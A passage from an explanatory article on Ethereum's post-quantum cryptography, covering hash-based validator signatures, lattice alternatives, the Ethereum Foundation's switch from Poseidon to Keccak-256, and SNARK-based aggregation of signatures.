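| 2 | 3 | 2.36 KiB | 9.0 KiB | 65 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 1.44 KiB | 16.5 KiB | 125 seconds |
| 8 | 255 | 1.06 KiB | 125 KiB | 979 seconds |

Digits of two or four bits offered the best balance between signature size and the hashing needed to check a signature. With eight bits, a signature is only a quarter smaller than with four, but checking it takes more than seven times as much hashing. For another hash function, Poseidon2, the researchers counted 176 calls to check a signature with two-bit digits, 333 with four-bit digits and 2,584 with eight-bit digits.

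They also compared the fixed sum with the old checksum. With four-bit digits, a checksum signature was slightly larger and took 18.2 KiB of hashing to check on average, but up to 32.1 KiB in the worst case. A fixed-sum signature always took 16.5 KiB. This predictability matters because Ethereum will have to merge thousands of these signatures into one proof, and the computation needed for that proof depends mainly on the number of hashes. Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues later improved the trade-off between signature size and hashing in *Technical Note* (2025), with a new way of turning messages into digits.

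Making a key last four times as long quadrupled the time needed to create it but added only about 50 bytes to a signature. Keys of 2³² slots, which last about 1,632 years, were too large for the prototype because it kept the whole tree in memory. The devnet software now avoids this by splitting the tree into smaller ones and storing only those it needs. Creating a key this size takes about 1.4 trillion hashes with the devnet settings, or a few hours on a modern computer with 8 to 16 cores, but the owner has to do it only once.

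The registry proposal gives the size of a devnet signature as 3,112 bytes, about 32 times that of a BLS signature. That figure assumes 64 chains, but the proposal's list of settings has 46, which would make the signature roughly 2,500 bytes. Both figures are for a version of Poseidon, so signatures made with Keccak-256 may differ in size. The public key is only 52 bytes, compared with 48 for BLS.

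### Signatures for people who can't keep count

Ordinary users do not sign on a schedule. They may have the same wallet on a phone and a laptop, and restore it from a written backup years later. A scheme that fails when the signer loses count of signatures would be risky for them. SPHINCS+, which NIST standardised in 2024 as SLH-DSA, does not require signers to keep count, so cryptographers call it "stateless".

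Its keys contain so many places to sign that a wallet can choose one by hashing the message with a random value. Two messages will rarely be assigned the same place, and if they are, each place holds a key that can safely sign a few messages.

Suppose such a key consists of three groups of eight secrets, and the hash of the message selects one secret from each group. After one signature, another message assigned to that key has a 1 in 512 chance of needing only secrets already revealed. After two signatures, the chance is at most 1 in 64. With eight groups of 65,536 secrets each, the second signature raises the chance from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹²⁰. Reuse weakens the key gradually, whereas a Winternitz key can fail the second time it is used.

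No wallet could build a single tree with enough places, so SPHINCS+ stacks smaller trees in layers. One-time keys in each tree sign the roots of the trees below, and the wallet computes only the trees that a signature needs. But every layer adds a Winternitz signature and another path to the root. The smallest signatures in NIST's 2024 standard are 7,856 bytes, and checking a SPHINCS+ signature takes roughly ten times as many hashes as checking an XMSS one. Validators can keep to a schedule, so SPHINCS+ would give them little in return for the larger signatures and extra hashing.

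NIST designed its standard for up to 2⁶⁴ signatures per key, far more than anybody needs for payments. *SPHINCS minus*, a post on the Ethereum researchers' forum, reports that an address needs only about 431 transactions a year to rank among the busiest 0.1% of active addresses. At that rate, a limit of 2²⁰ signatures would last more than 2,400 years. The post uses lower limits to make signatures smaller, but this makes more work for the signer. One version has signatures of 6,512 bytes and needs about 37,000 hashes to create a key and sign once. Another has signatures of 3,704 bytes but needs 4.3 million hashes. How much of this work a wallet can handle matters for the migration of user accounts.

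### Why quantum computers help so little

Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography by finding a hidden repetition in the multiples of a point. Hash functions have no known repetition of that kind, so an attacker with a quantum computer would have to use a general search method, which Lov Grover published in 1996.

Grover's algorithm starts with all possible inputs at once and makes the right one a little more likely with each step. To find one input among a million, an ordinary computer may have to try all of them, while a quantum computer needs about 800 steps. In general, the number of steps is about the square root of the number of possible inputs. A search through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as an ordinary computer would need for the best published attack on the curve behind Ethereum accounts. This is why *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*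 says that quantum computers "weaken but do not break" hash functions.

For leanXMSS, Drake and colleagues aimed for 128 bits of security against ordinary computers and 64 against quantum ones, which meets the lowest of NIST's security categories. Against ordinary computers, 64 bits would be far too few, but the steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, so extra machines help much less than usual. At a million steps a second, which is optimistic for a quantum computer computing a whole hash in each step, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 585,000 years. A million such machines would shorten that only a thousandfold, to about 585 years.

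Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum algorithm that can only feed inputs to a function and look at the outputs cannot improve on the square-root speedup. This is a stronger guarantee against quantum computers than anyone has for elliptic curves or lattices, but it doesn't cover attacks that use the inner workings of Keccak-256. Those workings are public, and nobody has proved that they contain no shortcut.

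### What an AI would have to find

An AI would also have to discover a shortcut. On an elliptic curve, relationships between private keys carry over to the public keys. For example, adding 1 to Alice's private key adds the point P to her public key. An attacker can calculate with such relationships without knowing any private key. A good hash function destroys them, leaving a human or AI mathematician much less structure to exploit.

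Hash functions can fail, however. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found two inputs with the same MD5 hash, and in 2017 researchers did the same for SHA-1. Both teams could choose both inputs. Finding an input that produces a given hash is much harder, and two decades after Wang's attack there was still no practical way to do it even for MD5.

That difference matters for leanXMSS. The Ethereum Foundation's *Introducing leanSig*, which presents the software library for these signatures, says that their security relies only on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. But according to the proof by Drake and colleagues, a forger would have to find an input that matches a hash the signer had already computed, work back from a hash to an input, or tell hashes apart from random numbers. Finding two freely chosen inputs with the same hash would not be enough.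 The signatures might therefore survive an attack like the ones on MD5 and SHA-1, although developers would want to replace the hash function afterward.

Drake and colleagues also listed these properties to avoid treating the hash function as both an ideal source of random answers and a particular program. Many proofs for signature schemes assume the ideal source, which no real program can be, but when Ethereum merges signatures, the proof system has to run the hash function as a particular program. The researchers also wanted to give other cryptographers definite targets to attack. They still used the ideal model to estimate how long the hashes should be, so their security levels hold only if nobody finds a weakness in the real function.

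Building signatures from hash functions also has a theoretical advantage, because it needs no special kind of mathematics beyond what every signature scheme needs. John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures are possible if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If AI somehow found a way to reverse every easily computed function, no signature scheme would be secure. Rompel's theorem does not show that Keccak-256 is a one-way function.

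### Hash functions or lattices

The main alternative is cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break it, an attacker who sees only a complicated description of a grid has to find a point unusually close to the origin. This is easy in two dimensions, but no fast method is known in hundreds of dimensions, even for quantum computers. NIST's main signature standard, ML-DSA (also known as Dilithium), and a more compact scheme called Falcon both rely on such problems being hard.

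The Foundation's researchers preferred hash functions for validators partly because hash functions are simpler. Drake and colleagues thought mistakes were easier to make when choosing settings for lattice schemes, and expected simple code to be easier to verify formally. They also found a drawback in each existing way of combining lattice signatures. One design ties signatures to time slots, much as leanXMSS does, but its signatures are larger than 32 KiB. A committee of 4,096 validators would produce 128 MiB of them, which the computers that combine votes would have to receive in about a second. Combining Falcon signatures using LaBRADOR, a lattice-based proof system, gives compact results, but the method's security proof uses a technique whose validity against quantum attackers is unclear.

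These objections are not final. The researchers recommended further work on lattices, and one of them, Benedikt Wagner, continued that work. In March 2026, he posted as b-wagn (2026) in *Lattice-based signature aggregation* about his group's new work on combining Falcon signatures.

Lattices also have advantages. A Falcon signature is only about 666 bytes and an ML-DSA signature 2,420, and users of either can sign any number of times without keeping count. The mathematics has also had a great deal of scrutiny. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* points out that ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that rests on the same family of problems, is already the world's most widely deployed post-quantum scheme. A weakness would affect much of the internet, so many people have reason to look for one.

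The venture capital firm a16z crypto pressed the argument further in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. It accepted that hash functions are a conservative choice, but objected that validators' signatures would then depend on complicated proofs to merge them. The objection is serious because a bug in the merging software could let somebody forge many validators' votes at once, however strong the hash function is. But merging Falcon signatures with LaBRADOR would also require complicated proofs, so switching to lattices would not remove the problem.

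Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-founder of Zcash, replied that the mathematical structure of lattices could make them an attractive target for AI. Both sides have something to gain, because the venture firm develops a lattice-based proof system and Ben-Sasson helped invent STARKs and co-founded a company that builds on them.

The recent evidence does not clearly favour Ben-Sasson. Most of NIST's post-quantum standards are based on lattices, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the discoveries they disclosed in December do not affect them. But Anthropic has already applied AI models to lattices in separate research. Hash functions still look like the safer long-term choice, because lattice signatures also use hash functions and would fail if either part did.

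The choice is less clear for users, who would benefit most from small signatures. Early in 2026, the Ethereum Foundation was still evaluating Falcon, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ for user accounts. Falcon's signatures are small, but creating them requires complex floating-point arithmetic, according to *PQC*, a mailing-list post on lattice signatures. Rounding errors and timing differences make such code hard to write safely.

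Buterin backed hash functions in the October debate but was open to lattices later. He favoured a system in which a user's device would turn any kind of signature into a hash-based proof before sending it to the network. A user who chose lattices would then mainly risk their own account, whereas a weakness in the validators' shared scheme would threaten the whole network.

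## Why the Foundation's researchers chose Keccak-256

Hash-based signatures work with any strong hash function, so Ethereum's developers must choose one. Until August 2026, the Foundation planned to use Poseidon, a recent function designed to be efficient to prove in SNARKs. In November, its researchers recommended Keccak-256 instead. Keccak-256 takes more computation to prove than some alternatives, but it is older, and cryptographers have studied it far more closely than Poseidon.

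### How Keccak-256 works

Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche designed Keccak for a public contest to choose a new US hash standard, SHA-3, and it won in 2012. NIST received 64 entries, and cryptographers eliminated dozens of them by publishing attacks, according to Khovratovich's *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (2026).

Keccak-256 uses a construction that its designers call a sponge. It keeps a state of 1,600 bits, all 0 at the start. It cuts the message into blocks of 1,088 bits (136 bytes), adding padding to fill the last one. It then "absorbs" the blocks one at a time. Wherever a block has a 1, Keccak-256 flips the matching bit among the first 1,088 bits of the state. After each block, it scrambles the whole state with a fixed procedure called Keccak-f. Once it has absorbed the last block, it "squeezes" out the hash by reading the first 256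 bits of the state.

A message of 300 bytes therefore takes three runs of Keccak-f, while a pair of 32-byte hashes in a Merkle tree takes only one.

Keccak-f is reversible, so anyone who knew all 1,600 bits of the final state could run it backwards. But the hash reveals only 256 of those bits. Messages also never directly change the last 512 bits of the state, so an attacker can't simply set the whole state to a convenient value.

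Keccak-f consists of 24 rounds. It arranges the state as a grid of five by five words, each 64 bits long, and every round applies the same five steps:

| Step | What it does | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | Combines each bit with two nearby columns of five bits | Spreads changes: flipping one bit before this step changes 11 bits after it |
| Rho | Rotates the bits within each word by a fixed distance that depends on the word | Carries changes along the words |
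| Pi | Moves the words to new places in the grid | Separates bits that have just affected each other |
| Chi | Flips a bit if the next bit in its row is 0 and the one after that is 1 | Stops attackers from describing the function with simple equations |
| Iota | Flips a few bits of one word, in a different pattern each round | Makes every round different |

For example, chi turns the row 10110 into 00100. The first bit flips because the next two bits are 0 and 1. The fourth bit flips for the same reason, since the row wraps around and the final 0 is followed by the 1 at the start.

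Chi is the only step that makes Keccak hard to reverse. The other four steps only move bits, flip them in fixed patterns or add them together, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. If Keccak used only those four, every bit of the hash would be a sum of message bits, and a laptop could find a message for any given hash by solving linear equations.

Ethereum's Keccak-256 differs from standard SHA3-256 only in its padding. The original Keccak adds a 1, as many 0s as the block needs, and a final 1. NIST inserted two more bits before that padding to distinguish the functions in the SHA-3 family. NIST published the standard in August 2015, a few days after Ethereum went live with the original version. The two functions are equally strong, but they produce unrelated hashes for the same message. The hash of an empty message begins with c5d246 in Keccak-256 and a7ffc6 in SHA3-256. Programmers still mix up the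 names, and people "sometimes (erroneously)" call Ethereum's function sha3, according to the description of the Ethereum Foundation's *eth-hash* software library.

### Why the Foundation wanted Poseidon

Ethereum already relied on Keccak-256, but the new validator signatures need a SNARK that can prove hundreds of thousands of hashes a second. For years, ordinary hash functions seemed far too slow to prove at that rate.

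Most SNARKs calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so one multiplication takes one equation. But hash functions like SHA2-256 and Keccak-256 work on individual bits. To combine two 32-bit words, which a processor does in a single instruction, the SNARK first has to split them into 64 numbers. It needs an equation such as b² = b to make sure each number is 0 or 1, and another equation for each pair of bits, which makes about 100 equations for one instruction. Dmitry Khovratovich, a researcher at the Foundation, explained the problem at Devcon in 2018, in *New hash functions for Ethereum, SNARKs, and STARKs*.

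In 2019, he and four colleagues published Poseidon, a function that avoids it. *Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues) reports that proving ordinary hashes often took more computation than any other part of a proof. Poseidon therefore works on the same kind of large numbers that the SNARK already uses. In each round, it raises some or all of these numbers to a small power, such as the cube, and mixes them by multiplying them by fixed constants and adding the results. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that one run often takes only hundreds of equations, compared with tens of thousands for SHA2-256.

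Poseidon and its variants became the usual choice for proof systems, and the talk *safe hash* lists Filecoin, Polygon and zkSync among the projects that used them. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum considers Poseidon hash to boost zero-knowledge proof efficiency* reported that in February 2025 Buterin encouraged cryptographers to study Poseidon because Ethereum might adopt it. By November 2025, the plans for leanVM, the Foundation's proving system for signatures, included special components for Poseidon2, the faster version.

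### What the attack programme found

The features that make Poseidon efficient to prove may also help attackers. Its equations involve only a few large numbers, often 16, which suits mathematicians' tools for solving systems of equations. The Foundation therefore paid people to attack it. The Ethereum Foundation's *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* (2021) offered $200,000 for attacks on several functions of this type. A second programme, which began in 2024, had a budget of more than $1.5 million, according to Khovratovich. Up to $992,000 of that was prize money for collisions in the original Poseidon.

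The worst result was an attack on Poseidon2 that two researchers at ETH Zurich published in February 2026. It exploits the lighter mixing that Poseidon2 uses to reduce computation. By choosing inputs carefully, an attacker can bypass some of the rounds, about four in a version with a state of 16 numbers. The recommended versions were still secure, but Khovratovich wrote that the attack "substantially erodes the security margin". The Foundation's programme went back to the original Poseidon, whose stronger mixing prevents an attacker from skipping four rounds in this way, though nobody had shown whether an attacker could skip three.

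In April, somebody won $32,000 for a partial collision in the original Poseidon with all its rounds. The winner had to find two inputs whose outputs agreed in three of their seven numbers, each about 31 bits long, for a total of 93 bits. A search that exploits no weakness in Poseidon could do this with about 2⁴⁶ hashes, which is feasible. The same search would need more than 2¹⁰⁸ hashes to match all seven numbers, and nobody had matched even four by May.

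Ivezic argues that the real difficulty was estimating how much work an attack on the full Poseidon function would take. Researchers had broken versions with fewer rounds, but could not reliably calculate how much work each further round would add. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”*, which presents a study done for the Foundation's programme, likewise called the function's security unclear.

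Some other blockchains had built Poseidon into their protocols so that smart contracts could use it cheaply. In February, Buterin resisted doing the same on Ethereum, because developers might soon have to switch to a different version, and every new client would still have to support the old one.

### Why it dropped Poseidon in August

On 13 August 2026, Justin Drake announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon on Ethereum's base network. He called the work an eight-year, eight-figure "rabbit hole". The Foundation had paused the collision prize 12 days earlier. Nobody had broken a recommended version of Poseidon, but Ethereum no longer needed the hash because other researchers had found a way to prove ordinary hashes quickly.

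They changed the arithmetic inside the SNARK. The new systems replace remainders after division by a large prime with number systems built up from 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. A bit is already a number the SNARK can use, and combining two bits is simple addition. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* had presented an early system of this kind, Binius, as evidence that functions like Poseidon were tailored to the artificial limits of existing SNARKs.

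This arithmetic suits Keccak particularly well. Four of the five steps in each round use only operations that take little computation in the new systems, and the fifth, chi, needs one multiplication per bit. With 1,600 bits and 24 rounds, each run of Keccak-f needs 38,400 one-bit multiplications.

In June 2026, Benedikt Bünz, Ron Rothblum and William Wang published Flock, a prototype that proves large batches of ordinary hashes. On one core of an Apple M4 Max laptop processor, it proved 82,100 runs per second of the core function of BLAKE3, a fast modern hash function, compared with 42,100 for SHA2-256 and 30,700 for Keccak. On ten cores, it proved more than 660,000 per second for BLAKE3.

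Ivezic estimated the proving speed Ethereum needs. Ethereum had 898,286 active validators in mid-August, each voting once per epoch, which makes about 28,000 votes in every 12-second slot. Checking a signature takes about 160 hashes, so a proof for all the votes has to cover about 374,000 hashes a second, plus the work of combining them. Buterin had given a lower estimate of 200,000. If Flock's speed on Keccak grew with extra cores as it did on BLAKE3, ten cores would have proved about 250,000 hashes a second. Keccak was therefore close to the required speed in June, but perhaps not fast enough.

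In August, Drake claimed that a laptop could prove about a million ordinary hashes a second. Part of the improvement came from a project in which AI optimised the proving code, but Ivezic found no paper or published method behind those results. The threat from AI gave the Foundation a reason to choose a more conservative hash function, and AI may also have helped make one fast enough to use.

Rothblum also argued that ordinary functions would leave developers free to replace the proof system later. Poseidon is efficient only in proof systems that use the number system it was designed for, so adopting it would tie Ethereum to those systems. Rothblum sat on the advisory board of the Foundation's Poseidon programme, but he also had an interest in the new approach because he helped design Flock.

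Poseidon still has defenders. *Poseidon(2)b*, by Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025), adapted it to the new arithmetic. On the Ethereum researchers' forum, *Poseidon2b is secure!* argued that the attack from ETH Zurich does not break the version its author used in another network. In the post's comparison using Binius, Keccak took 0.425 seconds to prove and Poseidon2b 0.564, so Poseidon had lost the advantage it was designed for. But checking the proof took about 47 milliseconds for Keccak and 6.5 for Poseidon2b. Fast checking matters in systems that check proofs inside other proofs, as leanVM would. Someone replied that the difference might come from how well each function was implemented, and the author agreed that the benchmark could not separate this from the effect of the functions themselves.

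### The comparison of five candidates

In August, Drake had said only that the Foundation would move to "SHA or BLAKE". Some news reports took this to mean SHA2-256, and others a version of BLAKE. The choice of Keccak-256 became public on 24 November, when the Foundation published its comparison of five candidates. Its researchers wanted the function with the most public analysis, and a security margin so wide that "breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis", as Danga quotes them. The table combines their findings with results from Flock and from published attacks on shortened versions of the functions.

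| Hash function | Age and public analysis | Security margin | Native speed | Proving speed | Present use in Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak-256 | 2008; very large record | Wide: 24 rounds, with actual collisions for 4 by 2012 | Slower than SHA2-256 | Over 500,000 runs of Keccak-f a second in leanVM | Addresses, balances and contract data |
| SHA2-256 | 2001; very large record | Narrower: 64 steps, with actual collisions for 31 by 2024 | Fast, with special instructions in many processors | 42,100 a second on one core in Flock | Consensus layer; contracts can also call it |
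| BLAKE2 | 2012; based on a finalist in the SHA-3 contest | 10 or 12 rounds, depending on the version | Fast | Probably slower than BLAKE3, which has fewer rounds | Contracts can call its core function |
| BLAKE3 | 2020; sparse record | 7 rounds | Very fast | About 2.2 million compressions a second on a machine with 16 vCPUs | None |
| Poseidon and Poseidon2 | 2019 and 2023; intensive but recent | Hard to estimate | Slow | Very fast in the systems it was designed for | None in the base protocol; some rollups use it |

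"Native speed" is how fast a computer calculates the hash without proving anything. A vCPU is a share of a processor in a rented cloud machine, often half a core. A compression is one run of the core function of BLAKE3 or SHA2-256, which takes in 64 bytes.

BLAKE3's figure is more than four times Keccak's, but that ratio is only a rough guide. Danga reports that the Keccak figure is for the analysis's "hardware target" but doesn't describe that hardware, so the two tests may have used different machines. A run of Keccak-f also takes in 136 bytes, more than twice as much as a BLAKE3 compression, so per byte, BLAKE3's lead is only about two to one. But one run of either function is usually enough for the short inputs in signatures, so the larger ratio is closer to what validators would experience.

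SHA2-256 is the closest alternative to Keccak-256. It is older, faster to calculate and already part of Ethereum. Flock also proved more SHA2-256 compressions per second than runs of Keccak-f, but some SHA2-256 hashes need more than one compression. Combining two 32-byte hashes in a Merkle tree takes two, because the hashes fill the first block and leave no room for padding. One core could prove about 21,000 of these combined hashes a second with SHA2-256 and 30,700 with Keccak-256, based on Flock's figures. SHA2-256 is still faster to prove for inputs of up to 55 bytes, which need only one compression.

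The better argument for Keccak-256 is its security margin. In 2012, Itai Dinur, Orr Dunkelman and Adi Shamir found actual collisions for a version with four of its 24 rounds, or 17%. For SHA2-256, Yingxin Li and colleagues reached 31 of 64 steps in 2024, or 48%. These percentages are not exactly comparable, because a round of Keccak does much more than a step of SHA2-256, and the remaining steps may be much harder to attack. But known attacks have clearly got further into SHA2-256.

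Keccak's designers also claim that it has been the subject of more published papers on attacks than any other unbroken hash function (Keccak Team, *News archives 2025*, 2025). The designers are not neutral, and the number of papers doesn't show the papers' quality. But the contest gave many capable people a reason to look for flaws, which makes the large number more meaningful.

### Why BLAKE3's speed was not enough

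BLAKE3 is a descendant of BLAKE, which lost to Keccak in the final of the SHA-3 contest. BLAKE3's designers cut the number of rounds to seven, from ten in the closest version of BLAKE2. On the forum Hacker News, a participant speaking for the designers confirmed the reduction and referred to a 2019 paper for the reasons.

In that paper, *Too Much Crypto*, Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued that designers had been wasting computing power on unnecessary rounds. He reviewed two decades of attacks and found that they improved slowly and then usually stalled well short of the full number of rounds. He proposed cutting the version of BLAKE2 that BLAKE3 builds on to seven rounds, and SHA-3 to ten.

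Nobody has published an attack that breaks BLAKE3, and seven of its rounds are not directly comparable with seven of Keccak's. But Aumasson's argument is based on how fast human researchers made progress. If AI speeds up that research, the pace of the past 20 years may be a poor guide to the next 20. The Foundation wants a function that will last for decades, so it has good reason to accept extra rounds that may turn out to be unnecessary.

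Keccak leaves only a narrow margin in speed. Its 500,000 hashes a second are about a third more than Ivezic estimates Ethereum needs, and combining the signatures takes up some of that surplus. BLAKE3 would provide almost six times what he estimates is needed. If the number of validators doubled, or if they voted twice as often, one machine of the kind the Foundation tested could no longer keep up using Keccak. Several machines would have to share the work, or the proof system would have to become faster. The Foundation can reasonably expect a faster proof system, because proof systems have recently improved very quickly. It can also add more computers, but it has no quick way to give BLAKE3 20 years of public analysis.

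### Whether AI could weaken hash functions too

If AI can find unexpected attacks on elliptic curves, it might find them on hash functions as well. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement of 28 July 2026, which Ivezic describes. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST is considering. The attack cut the estimated work for one version, HAWK-512, from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of more than four trillion. The research cost about $100,000 in computing charges.

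Anthropic also tried the model on Poseidon, the old hash function SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20. In each case, the model improved on the known attacks by less than a factor of ten, or fewer than 3.4 bits of security. This fits the Foundation's view that AI is more dangerous to cryptography with a rich mathematical structure. The Salsa20 result is also mildly reassuring about BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, whose core functions are distantly related to it.

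This evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic had published no paper on those three results by mid-August, and newer models may do better. The model made only slight progress on Poseidon, SHA-1 and Salsa20, so the results also don't support the popular argument that Poseidon's algebraic structure makes it an easier target for AI than the other two. Ivezic therefore argues only that young designs are harder to assess, which is enough to justify preferring Keccak. He does not claim that AI is especially dangerous to functions like Poseidon, and points out that Keccak is highly structured too.

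A wide margin protects against gradual progress. After the four-round collisions of 2012, researchers took until 2022 to publish an attack on six rounds of a close relative of Keccak-256, and that attack needs far too much computation to carry out. Each extra round has usually been much harder to attack than the last. AI would have to repeat that kind of advance many times to reach 24 rounds, and if the results were public, developers would see the attacks getting closer. Developers using SHA-1 had that kind of warning, because researchers published a theoretical attack 12 years before the 2017 collision.

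The leanXMSS signatures have some further protection, because collisions alone would not let anyone forge a signature. A forger would need something closer to finding an input for a given hash, and researchers have made less progress on attacks of that kind against Keccak.

But extra rounds do not help against every attack. If all the rounds of a function are identical, an attacker may be able to exploit the repetition no matter how many there are. Cryptographers have known about these "slide attacks" since 1999, and iota protects Keccak from them by making each round different. An AI could conceivably discover another weakness that survives any number of rounds. The Foundation allows for this, since it says only that a break would require new cryptanalysis.

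Keccak's first version had 18 rounds. In 2009, Aumasson and Willi Meier found that 16 of those rounds behaved in a slightly non-random way, and the designers raised the number to 24. The discovery wouldn't have helped anyone forge a hash, and later researchers extended similar findings to all 24 rounds, though their methods take more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ steps. Still, the designers had underestimated how many rounds such methods could reach, which is a good reason to keep the spare rounds.

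The Keccak Team itself thinks 24 rounds are more than necessary and offers faster versions with 12. Halving the rounds would roughly halve the computation needed for a proof. But Ethereum would have to add another hash function and give up the part of the security margin that matters most if AI makes attacks improve faster than expected.

### The risk of relying on one hash function

With Keccak-256 in all the new cryptography, the discovery of a single weakness in it could endanger validators' votes, user accounts and blobs at once. Using a different hash function for each purpose may therefore seem safer.

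That works only if Ethereum can survive the failure of one function. Suppose Keccak-256 and SHA2-256 each have an independent 1% chance of failing. If everything depends on Keccak-256, the chance of a disaster is 1%. If balances depend on Keccak-256 and signatures on SHA2-256, and either failure would be disastrous, the chance rises to about 2%. Ethereum already depends on Keccak-256 for addresses and balances, so using a second function for signatures would add a new way to fail without removing the old one.

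Relying on one function makes a disaster less likely, but it could also make the damage worse. If signatures and the fingerprints of Ethereum's balances used different functions, somebody might be able to forge signatures while the fingerprints stayed reliable. The community could then agree on the last state before the forgeries and restart from there. If both depended on the broken function, it would be harder to establish which records were genuine.

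A safer design would require two signatures on every vote, each built from a different hash function. A forger would have to break both, and under the same assumptions the chance of that is 0.01%. But the second signature would roughly double the data and increase the work of proving it, and Keccak alone already uses most of the available speed. Two signatures could still be a reasonable precaution for a large account that makes few payments.

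Using one function also spares client teams from maintaining a third general-purpose hash function alongside Keccak-256 and SHA2-256, as the Foundation pointed out. Researchers who verify the code have fewer components to check, and cryptographers can concentrate on one target. On balance, Keccak-256 is a sound choice for the validators' scheme, as long as developers keep a tested way to replace it.

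The new proof systems make replacing the hash function easier than it would have been with Poseidon, because they can also prove SHA2-256 or BLAKE3. It would still be a major change. A validator's public key is the root of a tree of hashes, so every validator would need a new key.

### What the recommendation still needs

The recommendation changes nothing on the live network. Cryptured's *Ethereum Foundation backs Keccak for post-quantum work* (2026) correctly distinguishes this design choice from a completed upgrade. Client developers could still prefer SHA2-256, and rollups that use Poseidon do not have to change.

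Researchers first have to turn the choice into exact specifications. The devnet version of leanXMSS used a form of Poseidon, which outputs lists of large numbers rather than strings of bits. With Keccak-256, they have to decide again how much of each hash to keep and how to turn a message into digits. Those decisions affect signature size and the number of hashes in each proof. Client teams can then take the specifications through the usual stages, from devnet to hard fork.

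The proving software needs at least as much scrutiny as the hash function. Flock's designers advise against using their prototype in production. In August, Drake gave preliminary targets of 2027 for a production-ready version of leanVM and 2028 for putting the new cryptography on the main network.

Recent experience suggests that mistakes are more likely in the software than in the hash function. In March 2026, the security firm OtterSec found the same type of flaw in six proving systems, including Binius64, the successor to Binius. In these systems, the prover has to answer unpredictable questions, which the software generates by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far. If the programmers leave something out of that hash, a cheater may be able to see the questions before choosing the missing part to fit them. Such a flaw can let somebody prove a false statement, however many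 rounds the hash function has.

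## Combining thousands of validator signatures into one proof

Ethereum needs proving software for validators' votes because hash-based signatures can't be added together the way BLS signatures can. If 10,000 validators cast the same vote, anyone can combine their BLS signatures into a single 96-byte signature. A list of who signed, at one bit per validator, adds 1,250 bytes. At 3,112 bytes each, the size on earlier devnets, 10,000 hash-based signatures take up 31 megabytes. Signatures had shrunk to 1.3 kilobytes by August 2026, according to *ethlambda*, a report by the software company LambdaClass on its own test network. At that size, 10,000 signatures still take up 13 megabytes, and developers have yet to settle the signature size for Keccak-256.

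The live network produces about 28,000 votes in every 12-second slot. Even at 1.3 kilobytes per vote, a node would need 24 megabits a second to receive them all. Nodes pass messages on to each other, so the average node would have to upload as much as it downloads. The hardware proposal EIP-7870 recommends an upload speed of 25 megabits a second for a validator that only votes. The signatures alone would leave almost none of that for blocks and blobs.

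According to *snark aggregation*, a page on the Foundation's post-quantum website, no known post-quantum signature scheme can merge signatures as BLS does. This is slightly too strong. Some lattice signatures can be added together, but only of a kind that the Foundation's researchers had already rejected as too large.

### From many signatures to one proof

The Foundation's solution sends most nodes a proof that the signatures are valid instead of the signatures themselves. Each validator signs its vote with leanXMSS and sends it to a subnet, a part of the network that carries only some of the votes. A computer called an aggregator collects the signatures there and checks them in leanVM, the Foundation's proving system. For each signature, leanVM hashes the message, completes the hash chains, follows the path to the root of the tree and compares the result with the validator's public key.

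leanVM records every step of this computation and uses the record to produce a SNARK, which proves that the signatures from all the validators on a given list passed the check. The aggregator can then discard the signatures. The proof has to be short and convincing, but it doesn't have to hide any of the data, because none of it is secret.

With several subnets, there are several proofs. Checking a proof is a computation, so leanVM can check two proofs and produce a third, which proves that both were valid. If the first two each covered 128 votes, the third covers 256 and is still about the same size as either of them. Repeating this "recursive" step gives one proof for the whole slot. A node that checks this final proof does not need the earlier proofs or the signatures, and does not have to trust the aggregators.

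Recursion makes overlapping groups of signatures easier to combine than BLS does. Adding two overlapping groups of BLS signatures counts some validators twice, but a recursive proof can show that everyone on the combined list signed at least once.

On the podcast Zero Knowledge, Thomas Coratger and a colleague from the Foundation explained why they had built leanVM, a small virtual machine that runs programs, instead of writing one fixed set of equations for signatures. leanVM has only four basic instructions, plus two special components for work that would be slow with those four. This small instruction set makes formal verification easier. Developers can also change the program, for instance to handle a different number of signatures, without redesigning the proof system.

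Folding may reduce the computation needed for merging. Coratger and Setty explore this technique in *Post Quantum Signature Aggregation*. It combines two claims into one claim of the same size and leaves the computationally intensive proof until the end. But Neo, a post-quantum folding scheme that Setty helped design, relies on lattices, so using it would bring back the kind of assumption that the Foundation wants to avoid for validators.

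### Hashing the record and testing it at random

The record of a computation with thousands of signatures is far too long to send to every node. leanVM therefore uses WHIR, a protocol that Gal Arnon, Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Eylon Yogev published in 2024. The prover puts the record into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, which commits the prover to every entry. It then reveals a few entries at random positions, each with its path to the root.

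Random checks alone would miss most cheating. If one entry in a million is false, 100 checks have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. So before hashing the record, the prover expands it into a longer list, in which a change to any entry in the record alters entries throughout the list.

Suppose the record is two numbers, 3 and 5. They define a straight line, which the prover extends to eight points: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17. If a cheater replaces the 5 with a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24. The two lists agree only at the first position, so a check at a random position will find a difference seven times out of eight. Real systems do the same with curves through millions of points.

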